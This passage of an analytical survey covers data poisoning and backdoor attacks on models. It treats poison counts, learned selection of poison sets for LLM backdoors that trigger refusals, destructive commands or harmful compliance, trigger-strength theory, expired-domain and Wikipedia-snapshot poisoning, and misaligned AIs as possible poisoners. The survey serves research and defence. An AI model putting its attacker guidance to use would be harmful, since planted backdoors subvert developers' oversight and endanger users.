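| Smiles in celebrity photos | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) | 3.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% (3) | 0.032% (16) | 5.3 times |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) | 2.5 times |
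| Whether one text implies another | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% (10) | 1.566% (39) | 3.9 times |

The new settings also made more realistic backdoors harder to plant. On CIFAR-10, four such attacks needed 2.7 to 3.7 times as much poison as before. A strengthened version of *Narcissus* needed 33 images instead of about 9, and a single-pixel trigger needed 294 instead of about 97. An attacker who had prepared 20 *Narcissus* images would have had twice as many as needed under the original settings but too few under the new ones, and could not have known which settings the victim used.

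In a small federated-learning test on CIFAR-10, the share of participants an attacker had to control rose from 4% to 9%. Main-task accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42 points, to below 50%. Even the milder settings may harm some classes more than others. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from the training data, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. This makes sense, because a model that learns little from a few odd examples will also learn little from a few legitimate ones.

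A requirement of 33 images will not stop an attacker who can supply hundreds. The extra resistance is more useful against an attacker who can supply few, especially a blind one, who can't tell that the requirement has tripled.

The audit's easy pattern may also not give the lower bound on poisoned images that its designers hoped for. *Checkerboard*'s faint trigger usually worked on CIFAR-10 with one poisoned image, while the audit pattern needed three. The trigger covers the whole image but has little effect on clean models, so the argument that large triggers are pointless does not apply to it. The comparison is inexact because the two studies trained their models differently, but it is still a reason not to treat the measured resistance point as a guaranteed minimum.

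### Choosing among billions of poison sets

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct comparison of attackers with and without test runs. It kept the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and poison count fixed, and varied only which examples carried the poison.

The main victim model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA on three backdoor tasks. In the refusal task, the model refuses harmless requests when a certain date appears. In the command task, it answers them with a destructive computer command. In the compliance task, a passphrase makes it agree to harmful requests. The small versions of these tasks used four, five and two poisoned examples respectively, mixed with 100 or 200 clean ones. The attacker chose the examples from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates, and there are about 27 billion ways to choose four from 900.

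To search so many combinations, Muhamed and colleagues trained a small language model on the results of earlier test runs to predict a poison set's strength from its text. They then used the predictions to choose promising sets for further tests.

| How the attacker chooses | Test runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random set (mean result) | None needed | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
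| Best of the sets ranked highest by a gradient-based score | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| The same method with more tests | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of many random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Learned selection | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |
| Learned selection | 3,000 | 78% | 91% | 74% | 81% |

Average success rose from 24% to 56% when attackers tested random sets and kept the best. Using the test results to guide the search added another 21 percentage points. The luck described earlier should have little effect on these figures, because the researchers chose the sets using one group of prompts and measured final success on another.

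The averages don't show how uneven blind attempts are. On the refusal task, 82% of random sets had no success, so the 4% average in the table reflects a small chance of getting a working backdoor, rather than a weak but usable one. A blind attacker would not learn the outcome before the victim deployed the model.

Access to the model's weights did not make up for having fewer test runs. The gradient-based score, which requires full access to the model, estimates how much each candidate would contribute to the attack. With ten test runs, its average success rate was 40%, compared with 77% for learned selection, which used 1,500 runs but no access to the model's internals. Some other scores of this kind did worse. On the compliance task, the sets selected using three of them failed completely, while random sets succeeded 28% of the time on average.

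The scores fail partly because examples affect one another during training. On the refusal task, a set of four examples built up through repeated testing reached 76%, while four copies of the best single example reached zero. Raising the score can even lower the success rate. When Muhamed and colleagues gave one score-based method 50,000 candidates instead of 900, it found sets with higher scores, but the sets' success rate on a small model fell from 36% to 16%.

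Simple rules for choosing examples may still help an attacker who cannot test. Yang and colleagues got more reliable results when they poisoned a varied selection of pictures, and the strongest sets in *Pick Your Poison* also covered varied topics. But the ten examples most typical of the best refusal sets did not overlap with the ten most typical of the best command sets, even though both tasks drew on the same pool. A blind attacker could choose varied examples, but could not have worked out from that rule which examples suited which task.

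Testing was also cheap, with one search of 1,500 test runs costing roughly $75 to $150 and taking about 76 hours on a single high-end chip. Most of the improvement in the predictions came from the first 500 runs. Random testing alone stopped improving sooner. On a model with 360 million weights, the best random set stayed at about 45% no matter how many sets the researchers tried, while learned selection reached 68% after about 370 runs.

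The gap between 24% and 77% is probably close to the most that testing can add, because Muhamed and colleagues deliberately set the poison counts near the smallest that worked, where the choice of examples matters most. In the series of refusal sets they built through repeated testing, the success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four.

An attacker who can add many more poisoned examples may hardly need to select them. Souly and colleagues reached 80% success in fine-tuning with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, without selecting them this way. The models and behaviours were different, so the figures can't be combined precisely, but they suggest that a blind attacker could largely make up for the lack of testing by adding dozens of examples. It would be useful to know how many extra examples would help an attacker as much as 1,500 test runs.

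### Larger victims and unfamiliar ones

Tests on a small surrogate can replace most full-scale tests if the surrogate closely resembles the victim. Muhamed and colleagues used predictions learned from the small tasks to choose poison for larger versions, which had five or nine poisoned examples, about 1,000 clean ones and twice as many passes through the data. They then tested ten candidates at full scale and kept the best.

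| Method on the larger versions | Full-scale test runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random set (mean result) | None needed | 20% | 29% | 34% | 28% |
| Best of ten random sets | 10 | 29% | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| Best of 120 random sets | 120 | 58% | 49% | 48% | 52% |
| Selection learned on the small versions | 10 | 80% | 69% | 58% | 69% |

The fairest comparison for learned selection is with the best of 120 random sets, because 120 full-scale runs take about as much computing time as the small-scale tests and the ten final runs combined. Learned selection was 17 points better on average. But the surrogate and the victim were the same model, and the attacker knew the clean data and settings. An outsider's surrogate would rarely match the victim so closely.

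The method also worked on other kinds of tasks. In one, a model with 4 billion weights turned written requests into computer commands, and the backdoor added a malicious download. Learned selection succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 47% for the best of 1,200 random sets.

In another experiment, the researchers poisoned two recorded shopping sessions so that an agent asked to buy trainers would choose a particular $690 pair. Across 750 random pairs of sessions, the average success rate was 8.5%. At least half of the pairs failed completely, but the best reached 84%. Learned selection raised this only to 91%, so nearly all of the benefit came from being able to test at all.

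The largest model attacked was Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, about 32 billion of them active at a time. The researchers fine-tuned it through a commercial service and never used its weights or gradients. The training data contained two poisoned examples and 200 clean ones. Random sets made the model refuse 16% of triggered requests on average. The best of 200 random sets reached 46%, and learned selection reached 72% with a similar number of tests.

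The 72% may be slightly too high, because it is the best result among ten finalists on the final test prompts and so is probably partly luck. Results on this service varied by about 7 points between runs, which is far too little to explain the 56-point gap between the selected set and the average random one.

The benefit of testing was much less dependable when the victim was a different model. Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets selected for Llama-3-8B and ten random sets, and trained nine other models on each, five from the Llama family and four from other families. For each model, they compared the best selected set with the best random one, using the loss on the attacker's chosen output instead of the success rate. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor.

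The selected sets did better than the random sets on six of the nine models for refusal, six for compliance and four for the command task. That is 16 of 27 comparisons, and chance alone would give 13 or 14. In 15 of the comparisons, the two losses differed by less than 0.05. For the command task on Mistral-7B, the model gave each piece of the malicious command a probability of about 99% with the best random set, compared with about 65% with the best selected set.

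Even this comparison favors the attacker, because finding the best of ten sets for each model takes ten test runs on that model, while a blind attacker would have to commit to one set. Averaged over all nine models, many of the selected sets beat the typical random set on refusal and compliance, so testing sets on one model may still be better than choosing at random. But most of a set's advantage on the original model seems not to have transferred to other models.

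A change in the victim's clean data could also make the attack fail. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data without changing the poison, the success rate fell to zero on all three tasks. This happened with full-batch training, which uses every example in every update and makes the results exactly repeatable. With ordinary training on batches of 32 examples, the attack still partly worked, with a success rate that varied widely between random seeds and reached 71% in some runs.

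Muhamed and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise of small-batch training, but simple arithmetic may explain much of it. In full-batch training with 200 clean and four poisoned examples, each poisoned example makes up 1/204 of every update. Doubling the clean data reduces this to 1/404, while the number of updates stays the same. With batches of 32, a poisoned example makes up 1/32 of one update in every pass through the data, however large the dataset is. Extra clean data adds updates without poison but does not dilute the poisoned ones. If this is right, the complete failure results partly from an unusual training method, and adding clean data is a weaker defence than it first appears.

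Small-batch training also makes each test less informative for an attacker. In the full-batch experiments, a set that worked once was certain to work again on the same pipeline, but in ordinary small-batch training it may fail the next time.

### What defenders can learn, and what they can hide

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that defenders who test only random poison sets will underestimate the worst case. They argue that a claim about a system's safety means little unless it states how many test runs the attacker could make. This is persuasive where attackers can test. For a blind attacker, who must choose a set without testing it, the average over random sets is a reasonable estimate of expected success. Defenders often can't tell which kind of attacker they face, so it would be better to report the full distribution of success rates. For the shopping agent, random pairs succeeded 8.5%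 of the time on average, but one in 20 succeeded at least 66% of the time.

These results don't show how well existing defences would work, because Muhamed and colleagues selected only for attack success and did not try to avoid filters or human inspection. A set chosen for attack success might be easier or harder to detect than a random one.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), a rough research note, considers attackers who want to give a future AI system a hidden loyalty to some person or group. It suggests that such attackers may gain a very strong advantage if they can repeatedly test their poison against a company's data filters and audits. If so, the company might try to deny them this feedback by restricting the details of those defenses to a small number of staff.

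The note leaves open how large the advantage is and proposes contests to measure it. One team fixes its filters and audits, and an opposing team tries to get a poisoned model past them. If the attackers fail, they receive more powers, such as being able to keep practising against the fixed defences. Comparing their success before and after that change would directly measure the value of feedback on defences rather than on training settings.

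Earlier experiments give some reason to expect secrecy to help defenders. Poorly informed attackers rarely succeeded in Suciu and colleagues' malware study, and in federated learning the better attack depended on which defence the server used.

Keeping the details of the filters secret offers limited protection against insiders. Forethought lists employees among the possible attackers, along with foreign governments and misaligned AI systems. An employee may know how the filters work and might even be able to run them. Sharing the details with fewer people reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

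Attackers can also get feedback without knowing the pipeline. If the finished model is public, they can try the trigger on it and adjust their poison for the next version. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models in effect sells test runs, as the Kimi-K2.5 experiment shows. Those tests would show which examples work well on that model, but not how the company filters its own training data.

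Keeping training details secret also does little against an attack that doesn't depend on them. An attacker who can supply ten times the necessary poisoned data has less reason to care about the exact learning rate, and one who uses a simple trigger may not need to know the architecture. Secrecy works best against attackers who have little poisoned data and a complicated goal.

Hiding a defence also has a drawback, because outside researchers can't find flaws in a filter they can't examine. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret key, because systems that rely on a secret design tend to fail once someone works out the design. A poisoning filter has no obvious equivalent of the key, so it is harder to publish the design and still keep some part of the defence secret.

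Some information can stay private without preventing outside review. A company could publish how its filter works in general but not which examples it rejected, so that contributors don't learn which of their attempts got through. It could also choose its final training settings after it stops collecting data. Forethought suggests letting defenders move last in this way in its contests. Even an attacker who knew everything about the previous version would then have to submit their poisoned data before the new settings existed. This would not help much if the company used nearly the same settings every time.

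## Mathematical analyses of poison quantity and trigger strength

An attacker who can't test an attack has to extrapolate from published experiments to a system that may differ from all of them. A formula could predict how much poison or how strong a trigger the attack needs in untested conditions. Several researchers have derived such formulas for models simple enough to solve exactly, though it is often unclear how far the results apply to large neural networks.

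### Two clouds of data and a shifted fraction

Two analyses from 2026 use nearly the same model of poisoning. Clean inputs fall into two classes, centred at μ and −μ, with Gaussian noise around each centre. The attacker takes a small fraction of one class, adds a trigger αv to each of those inputs and gives them the other class's label. The unit vector v sets the trigger's direction, such as a particular pattern of pixels, and α sets its strength.

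How conspicuous a trigger is depends on its strength relative to the noise, which is how much clean inputs typically vary along the trigger's direction. A trigger of strength 3 is conspicuous where clean inputs vary by 0.5 and easy to miss where they vary by 10. Below, A stands for the trigger's strength divided by this noise.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) assumes that the attacker uses the same trigger during and after training, and calculates how strong it has to be. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) holds the trigger used after training fixed and varies only the one in the training data. This difference leads to quite different advice for an attacker.

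### How the required strength depends on the poison fraction

Seddik and Seddik compare two classifiers. The first is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The second adds one quadratic term:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

Here u is a direction onto which the model projects its input, and β is the weight on the square of that projection. The comparison represents two ways of training a neural network. In "lazy" training, the network's internal features hardly change, and training adjusts only how the network combines them. In feature learning, the features themselves change, so u can turn towards the trigger.

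Let π be the fraction of the attacked class that is poisoned. The two classes are the same size, so the poisoned fraction of the whole training set is π/2.

In the linear model, training gives the trigger's direction a weight roughly proportional to πA. Adding the trigger to an input moves it a distance A in that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πA². In the quadratic model, the squared measurement is about A² on poisoned inputs, so training gives it a weight proportional to πA². Adding the trigger to an input again produces a squared measurement of about A², so the score changes by an amount proportional to πA⁴.

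To keep the attack equally successful as the poison fraction π falls, the attacker has to increase the trigger strength A so that πA² stays constant in the linear case and πA⁴ in the quadratic case. The required strength therefore scales as π^(−1/2) without feature learning and as π^(−1/4) with it. Cutting the poison fraction 100-fold requires a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear case and about 3.2 times as strong in the quadratic case.

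For small poison fractions, the attack success rate is approximately

Φ(−S + q(1 + 2S²)/S)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and S measures how far apart the clean classes are. The quantity q is πA²/(πA² + 2) for the linear model and πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) for the quadratic one. Take S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, and suppose the attacker poisons one in 10,000 examples of the attacked class. With A = 20, the attack succeeds 8% of the time on the linear model and 92% on the quadratic one. With A = 10, the rates are 7% and 22%. A model without any poison would already misclassify 7% of these inputs, so the linear model has almost no backdoor in either case.

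The attack's success rate never reaches 100% in either model, however strong the trigger, because noise causes some triggered inputs to still be classified correctly. With S = 1.5, the limit is about 98.5%. Feature learning lets the attacker get close to this limit with a much weaker trigger.

### Why clean accuracy barely moves

Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π² in both models. The poison slightly moves the boundary between the classes, so the classifier makes more mistakes on the attacked class and fewer on the other. These two effects cancel to first order in the average accuracy.

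The changes on the two classes don't cancel if the victim measures each class separately. With S = 1.5 and π = 1%, the formulas give a fall of about 0.3 percentage points on the attacked class and an equal rise on the other. Differences that small would be hard to distinguish from chance without a very large test set.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove a similar result that holds well beyond this model. The loss on clean data generally rises with the square of the poison fraction whenever the training loss depends smoothly on that fraction and clean training has reached a well-defined optimum. But when they pretrained language models on randomly corrupted text, the damage followed a non-integer power of the fraction, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare but informative examples, together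 with limited training time, stop the loss from depending smoothly on the fraction. Their mechanism gives exponents below two, which would make small amounts of poison more harmful than the square rule predicts.

Halder and colleagues studied general corruption, without triggers, at higher fractions than backdoor attacks use. Their results therefore don't show that a backdoor would noticeably damage a language model, but they give reason to doubt that the cancellation in the Gaussian model is what keeps such damage small.

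### What the image experiments tested

Seddik and Seddik checked the two laws on pairs of similar classes from three image collections: handwritten 3s and 8s, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. For each pair, they estimated the class centres and noise from its images, drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian distributions with those centres and noise, and searched for the weakest trigger that reached a 60% or 90% success rate. As π varied from 1% to 36%, the required strength scaled with π to a power close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic one.

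With 1% of the attacked class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack on the digits succeeded 97% of the time on the quadratic model and 15% on the linear one. For ships and birds, with a trigger of strength 3, it succeeded 97% of the time on the quadratic model and 28% on the linear one. The comparison on the digits is imperfect because the quadratic model was also more accurate without the trigger, at 97% against 85%, although in theory both models should have the same clean accuracy.

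The training points in these tests were Gaussian by construction, so the tests confirm the algebra better than its relevance to photographs. In a separate, more relevant experiment, Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network with and without feature learning. The version that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction they tried. This supports the direction of the result but is weaker evidence for the exact power of −1/4.

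The analysis also sets u to the direction most sensitive to the trigger instead of training it. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, with π = 10%, the success rate still came within three percentage points of the best possible. The trained u had an overlap with the ideal direction of 0.95 for a trigger with A = 4 and 0.64 for one with A = 16. The quadratic term starts to dominate once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which is 0.1 when π is one in 10,000. A random direction among the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would typically have an overlap of about 0.02, so a network whose features stayed random would behave like the linear model.

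### Does this explain the constant count in language models?

Seddik and Seddik present their second law as a possible mechanism for the nearly constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found. The law makes small poison fractions less of an obstacle, but it does not predict a constant count.

If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grows, the poison fraction shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. Under the second law, the required trigger strength then grows as the fourth root of that size. In Souly and colleagues' main pretraining experiments, the largest model was trained on about 22 times as much data as the smallest. The second law would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong for the largest model, and the first law would require one about 4.7 times as strong. They used the same kind of trigger throughout.

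Both laws predict that an attacker using a trigger of fixed strength must poison a constant *fraction* of the data, which is the older belief that the language-model experiments overturned. The assumptions make this prediction unavoidable. Seddik and Seddik calculate the best possible fit to an unlimited supply of data, so their equations contain only proportions, not the number of poisoned examples.

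Larger language models might represent a rare phrase more distinctly, which would make the trigger stronger and could make up the factor of 2.2. This is a guess, because the theory does not include model size. It is also unclear what trigger strength means for text, where a phrase is either present or absent.

### Spare capacity and a count that doesn't grow

An older theory, from *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), gives a poison count that does not depend on the amount of clean data. It assumes that some available classifier labels every clean input correctly, and that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training set, including the poisoned examples.

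Suppose the top-left pixel is black in every clean image. The clean data then places no constraint on the weight that a linear classifier gives to this pixel. If the attacker adds images in which the pixel is white and the label is false, the classifier can use that weight to fit them without changing its answers on clean images. Even a million more clean images would not prevent this, because the pixel is black in all of them. A rare trigger phrase works similarly in text, because clean data seldom contains it.

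Manoj and Blum call this room for extra behaviour "memorization capacity". It is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which the classifier could give any labels while still answering correctly on clean data. They count this capacity over the sets of inputs that the available triggers can produce, and prove that a backdoor attack can meet their definition of success if the capacity is at least one, but not if it is zero. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. For a linear classifier with d inputs whose clean data varies in only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s.

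The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is proportional to

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker can accept failure, and δ is the accepted chance that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean dataset does not appear.

The formula greatly overestimates how many poisoned examples an attack needs, so an attacker couldn't use it to decide how many to prepare. A linear classifier on small colour images has a V of about 3,000, which implies on the order of 30,000 poisoned images for a 90% success rate, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. Experiments on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 have succeeded with 20 poisoned images. The theorem does show that the number needed does not have to grow with the amount of clean data.

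A second theorem is more useful to an attacker who cannot see the data, because it doesn't require knowing which directions the clean data occupies. If d is large enough compared with s, and a clear gap separates the clean classes, a trigger in a randomly chosen direction will work with high probability. The attacker still needs real examples of the class they want the model to misclassify, because the poisoned examples are altered copies of those.

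Having no spare capacity rules out a perfect backdoor in a noiseless problem but offers much less protection in a noisy one. In one of Manoj and Blum's examples, a linear classifier's clean data fills every part of the region that inputs can come from. This leaves no free direction, so no backdoor can exist under their definition. The Gaussian clouds also fill all of space, yet Seddik and Seddik find backdoors in a linear classifier if the trigger is strong enough. The results are compatible because the clouds overlap, so every classifier makes some errors, and the attacker settles for succeeding most of the time.

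The condition probably excludes few large neural networks, since they can memorise even randomly assigned labels and so almost certainly have spare capacity. The assumption of error-free training limits the theory more. It is realistic for many image classifiers, which can fit their training sets completely, but language models never predict every token of their pretraining text correctly. The theory is therefore a plausible explanation for the constant poison count reported by Souly and colleagues, but it has not been proven to apply to their models.

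### When a stronger trigger works less well

Flynn and colleagues show that strengthening the trigger in the training data can backfire when its strength in use is fixed, whereas both theories so far suggest that an attacker in doubt should make the trigger stronger. For example, an attacker may be limited to a small sticker on a real road sign but free to add a much more vivid one to the training images.

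A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that the model learns only a small weight on the trigger. Suppose an input's score has to rise by 10 before the model gives the attacker's label. If the training trigger has strength 2, the model needs a weight of 5 in the trigger's direction. If it has strength 10, a weight of 1 is enough, and training does little to increase it further. A trigger of strength 2 on a real input then adds 10 to the score if the model was trained with the weaker trigger, but only 2 if it was trained with the stronger one.

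A training trigger that is too weak fails for a different reason, because the model can hardly tell the poisoned examples from clean ones. The best strength lies in between. Flynn and colleagues derive it for linear classifiers, extending *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), which assumed data without structure. Their main formulas concern the trigger alignment, which is the weight the trained model gives to the trigger's direction. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, it is approximately

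φb(1 + 2(1 − φ)a)α / (1 + a + φb(1 + (1 − φ)a)α²)

Here φ is the poison fraction of the whole training set. The number a (τg_μμ in the original notation) measures how clearly the clean classes differ, and b (τg_vv) measures how clearly a trigger of strength one stands out from the noise. The top of the fraction grows with α and the bottom with α², so the alignment rises at first and then falls. It peaks where

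α² = (1 + a) / (φb(1 + (1 − φ)a))

With a = b = 1, the peak is near 4.5 for a poison fraction of 5% and near 10 for a poison fraction of 1%. The table lists the formula's predicted alignment at several training strengths.

| Training strength α | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.121 |
| 4.5 | 0.056 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

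The attack success rate also depends on how firmly the model recognises the clean classes, so it may peak at a somewhat different strength. The success rate must also eventually fall, because the alignment shrinks towards zero while the trigger in use stays the same. Seddik and Seddik find no such fall because their attacker strengthens both triggers together, so the alignment shrinks roughly as fast as the trigger in use grows, and success levels off.

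### What this means for an attacker who cannot test

The best strength depends on the poison fraction, which a blind attacker often doesn't know. Someone who contributes 500 poisoned examples to a dataset they expect to hold 50,000 would plan for 1% and choose a strength of 10. If the victim keeps only 10,000 examples, the fraction is 5% and the trigger is more than twice as strong as it should be. The alignment is 0.123, a quarter below the best possible. It is still higher than the attacker had planned for, because the larger fraction raises it.

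Moderate errors in the trigger's training strength leave much of the alignment intact. If the training strength is r times the best one, the formula puts the alignment at 2r/(1 + r²) of its maximum, and the loss is the same whether the trigger is too strong or too weak by that factor. When poison is rare, the best strength varies roughly as the inverse square root of the poisoned fraction. An attacker who misjudges the fraction tenfold therefore gets the strength wrong by a factor of about 3.2 and loses 43% of the alignment. Misjudging the fraction 100-fold loses 80%.

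Choosing a very strong trigger just to be safe would be the more serious mistake. At a strength of 40, the alignment with 5% poison is less than a quarter of its peak and hardly better than with 1% poison. With triggers that strong, adding more poisoned examples stops helping and can even weaken the backdoor. In this example, added examples weaken the backdoor at 5% poison only when the strength exceeds about 47, ten times the best value. At ordinary strengths, more examples do help, so extra examples are a safer hedge than extra strength. An attacker with test runs could avoid the problem by trying several strengths and keeping the best.

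The attacker can also compensate after training by using a stronger trigger, if nothing limits its strength at inference. Doubling the trigger's strength doubles its effect on a linear model's score, which fits the *Checkerboard* results with a double-strength trigger.

### A check on a deep network

Flynn and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. They added a two-by-two-pixel patch to some of the aeroplanes and labelled those pictures as cars, with a poison fraction of 5%. They varied the strength of the training trigger across 20 values from 0 to 1.5, with 25 training runs at each. The trigger applied at test time always had strength 0.5, which changes each colour value in the patch by about 14% of the brightness range.

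As the training trigger grew stronger, the attack success rate rose, peaked and then declined, as in the theory, while the network's clean accuracy rose slightly. At strength zero, the poisoned examples are mislabelled aeroplanes, and they pull the boundary between the classes in the wrong direction. A strong trigger lets the model deal with them separately.

The gain in clean accuracy appears in the theory only when data is limited. Flynn and colleagues assume that the numbers of inputs and training examples are comparable, which leaves some random error in the trained weights. In their calculation for CIFAR-10 images, with about 3,100 inputs and 9,600 examples, this error accounted for a fifth of the variance in the classifier's output. With unlimited data, the error would disappear, and making a strong trigger stronger would no longer affect clean accuracy.

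ResNet-18 is not a linear model, so the experiment is good evidence that the peak is not just a result of the simplified mathematics. But the experiment covered only two classes, one small network, and training triggers at most three times as strong as the one in use. It does not show that the formula would find the right strength for another network, and Flynn and colleagues did not test language models.

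### Choosing the trigger's direction

According to the theories, a trigger works best in a direction where clean data varies little. Flynn and colleagues prove this for squared loss, and their ResNet-18 results show the same pattern across 20 directions. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) had similarly concluded that the best direction is where clean examples become rare most quickly.

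Seddik and Seddik write instead that a trigger needs less strength in a direction of large variation, but this contradicts their own formula, in which the required α is inversely proportional to a quantity that is *smaller* in such directions. Their image experiments used the direction of greatest variation for stealth, but by the same formula this direction requires the most strength. Triggers in other directions should have needed even less strength than they report.

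This is probably the most practical result here for a blind attacker, because general knowledge about a type of data can suggest a suitable direction. For example, clean photographs vary little in the direction of the *Checkerboard* trigger. However, the theory assumes that the trigger reaches the model intact, and moderate blurring defeated this one.

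## What has been seen outside the laboratory

Most experiments start with the poison already in the victim's training pipeline. A real attacker has to get it there, and the model then has to learn the backdoor from it. Researchers have shown that outsiders could reach real pipelines, and thieves and propagandists have reached some. But as of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a deployed model that acquired a backdoor from an attacker who couldn't test it.

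### Buying part of a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied whether an outsider with little money could place chosen examples in datasets that people actually use. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions or labels, so users must download the pictures from the original websites. If a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses.

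The researchers found expired domains in every dataset they checked. The table shows five of these datasets. The last two columns give minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
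| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones are not safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of the domains hosting its images had already expired when it was released.

To count the downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests to them, without serving any pictures. They identified more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. An attacker who owned the domains would get a little feedback from the same requests, which would show that someone had collected the poison, but not what they trained or whether the backdoor worked.

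The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so they must choose pictures whose existing captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter reject a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. Both attacks target single pictures and use no trigger, so they are better evidence that an attacker can alter training data than that a backdoor would work.

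### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers who train models on Wikipedia use periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. In 2022, the snapshot software went through articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could use one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

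They combined these predictions with 18 months of records showing how long edits lasted before someone reversed them. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. In other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. A blind attacker may need far fewer articles, since 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor in pretraining.

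### The fixes and their cost

The defence against expired domains is to publish a hash of every picture, so that the download software can discard any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets now include hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

The hash check discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, so most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless. A developer who wants as much data as possible therefore has a strong reason to skip the check. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset used them. Three datasets released after the researchers first published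 their warning had no hashes.

One recommended defence for Wikipedia is to snapshot the articles in random order. Another is to hold each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the expired-domain attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one among the Conceptual Captions 3M domains with more than ten images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains served at least one altered picture. That was far too many to investigate, so they examined a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changes,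 and found nothing malicious. Their search would probably have exposed a large and careless attack, but it could easily have missed one that used a few dozen pictures.

### Propaganda in web archives

Some organisations have already put large amounts of misleading text where developers collect training data. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes articles in huge numbers, and DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, considers it almost certain that the network is trying to influence language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

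DFRLab then tested whether such text ends up in a model's weights. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times before the model's training data ended in December 2023. Most of the Pravda material is newer than that, so DFRLab couldn't use this model to test whether that material has any effect.

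Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the text. DFRLab rightly concludes that archived pages aren't guaranteed to be in the training data, since Meta filters its data. But the test doesn't show whether Meta removed these pages or the model trained on them without memorising them.

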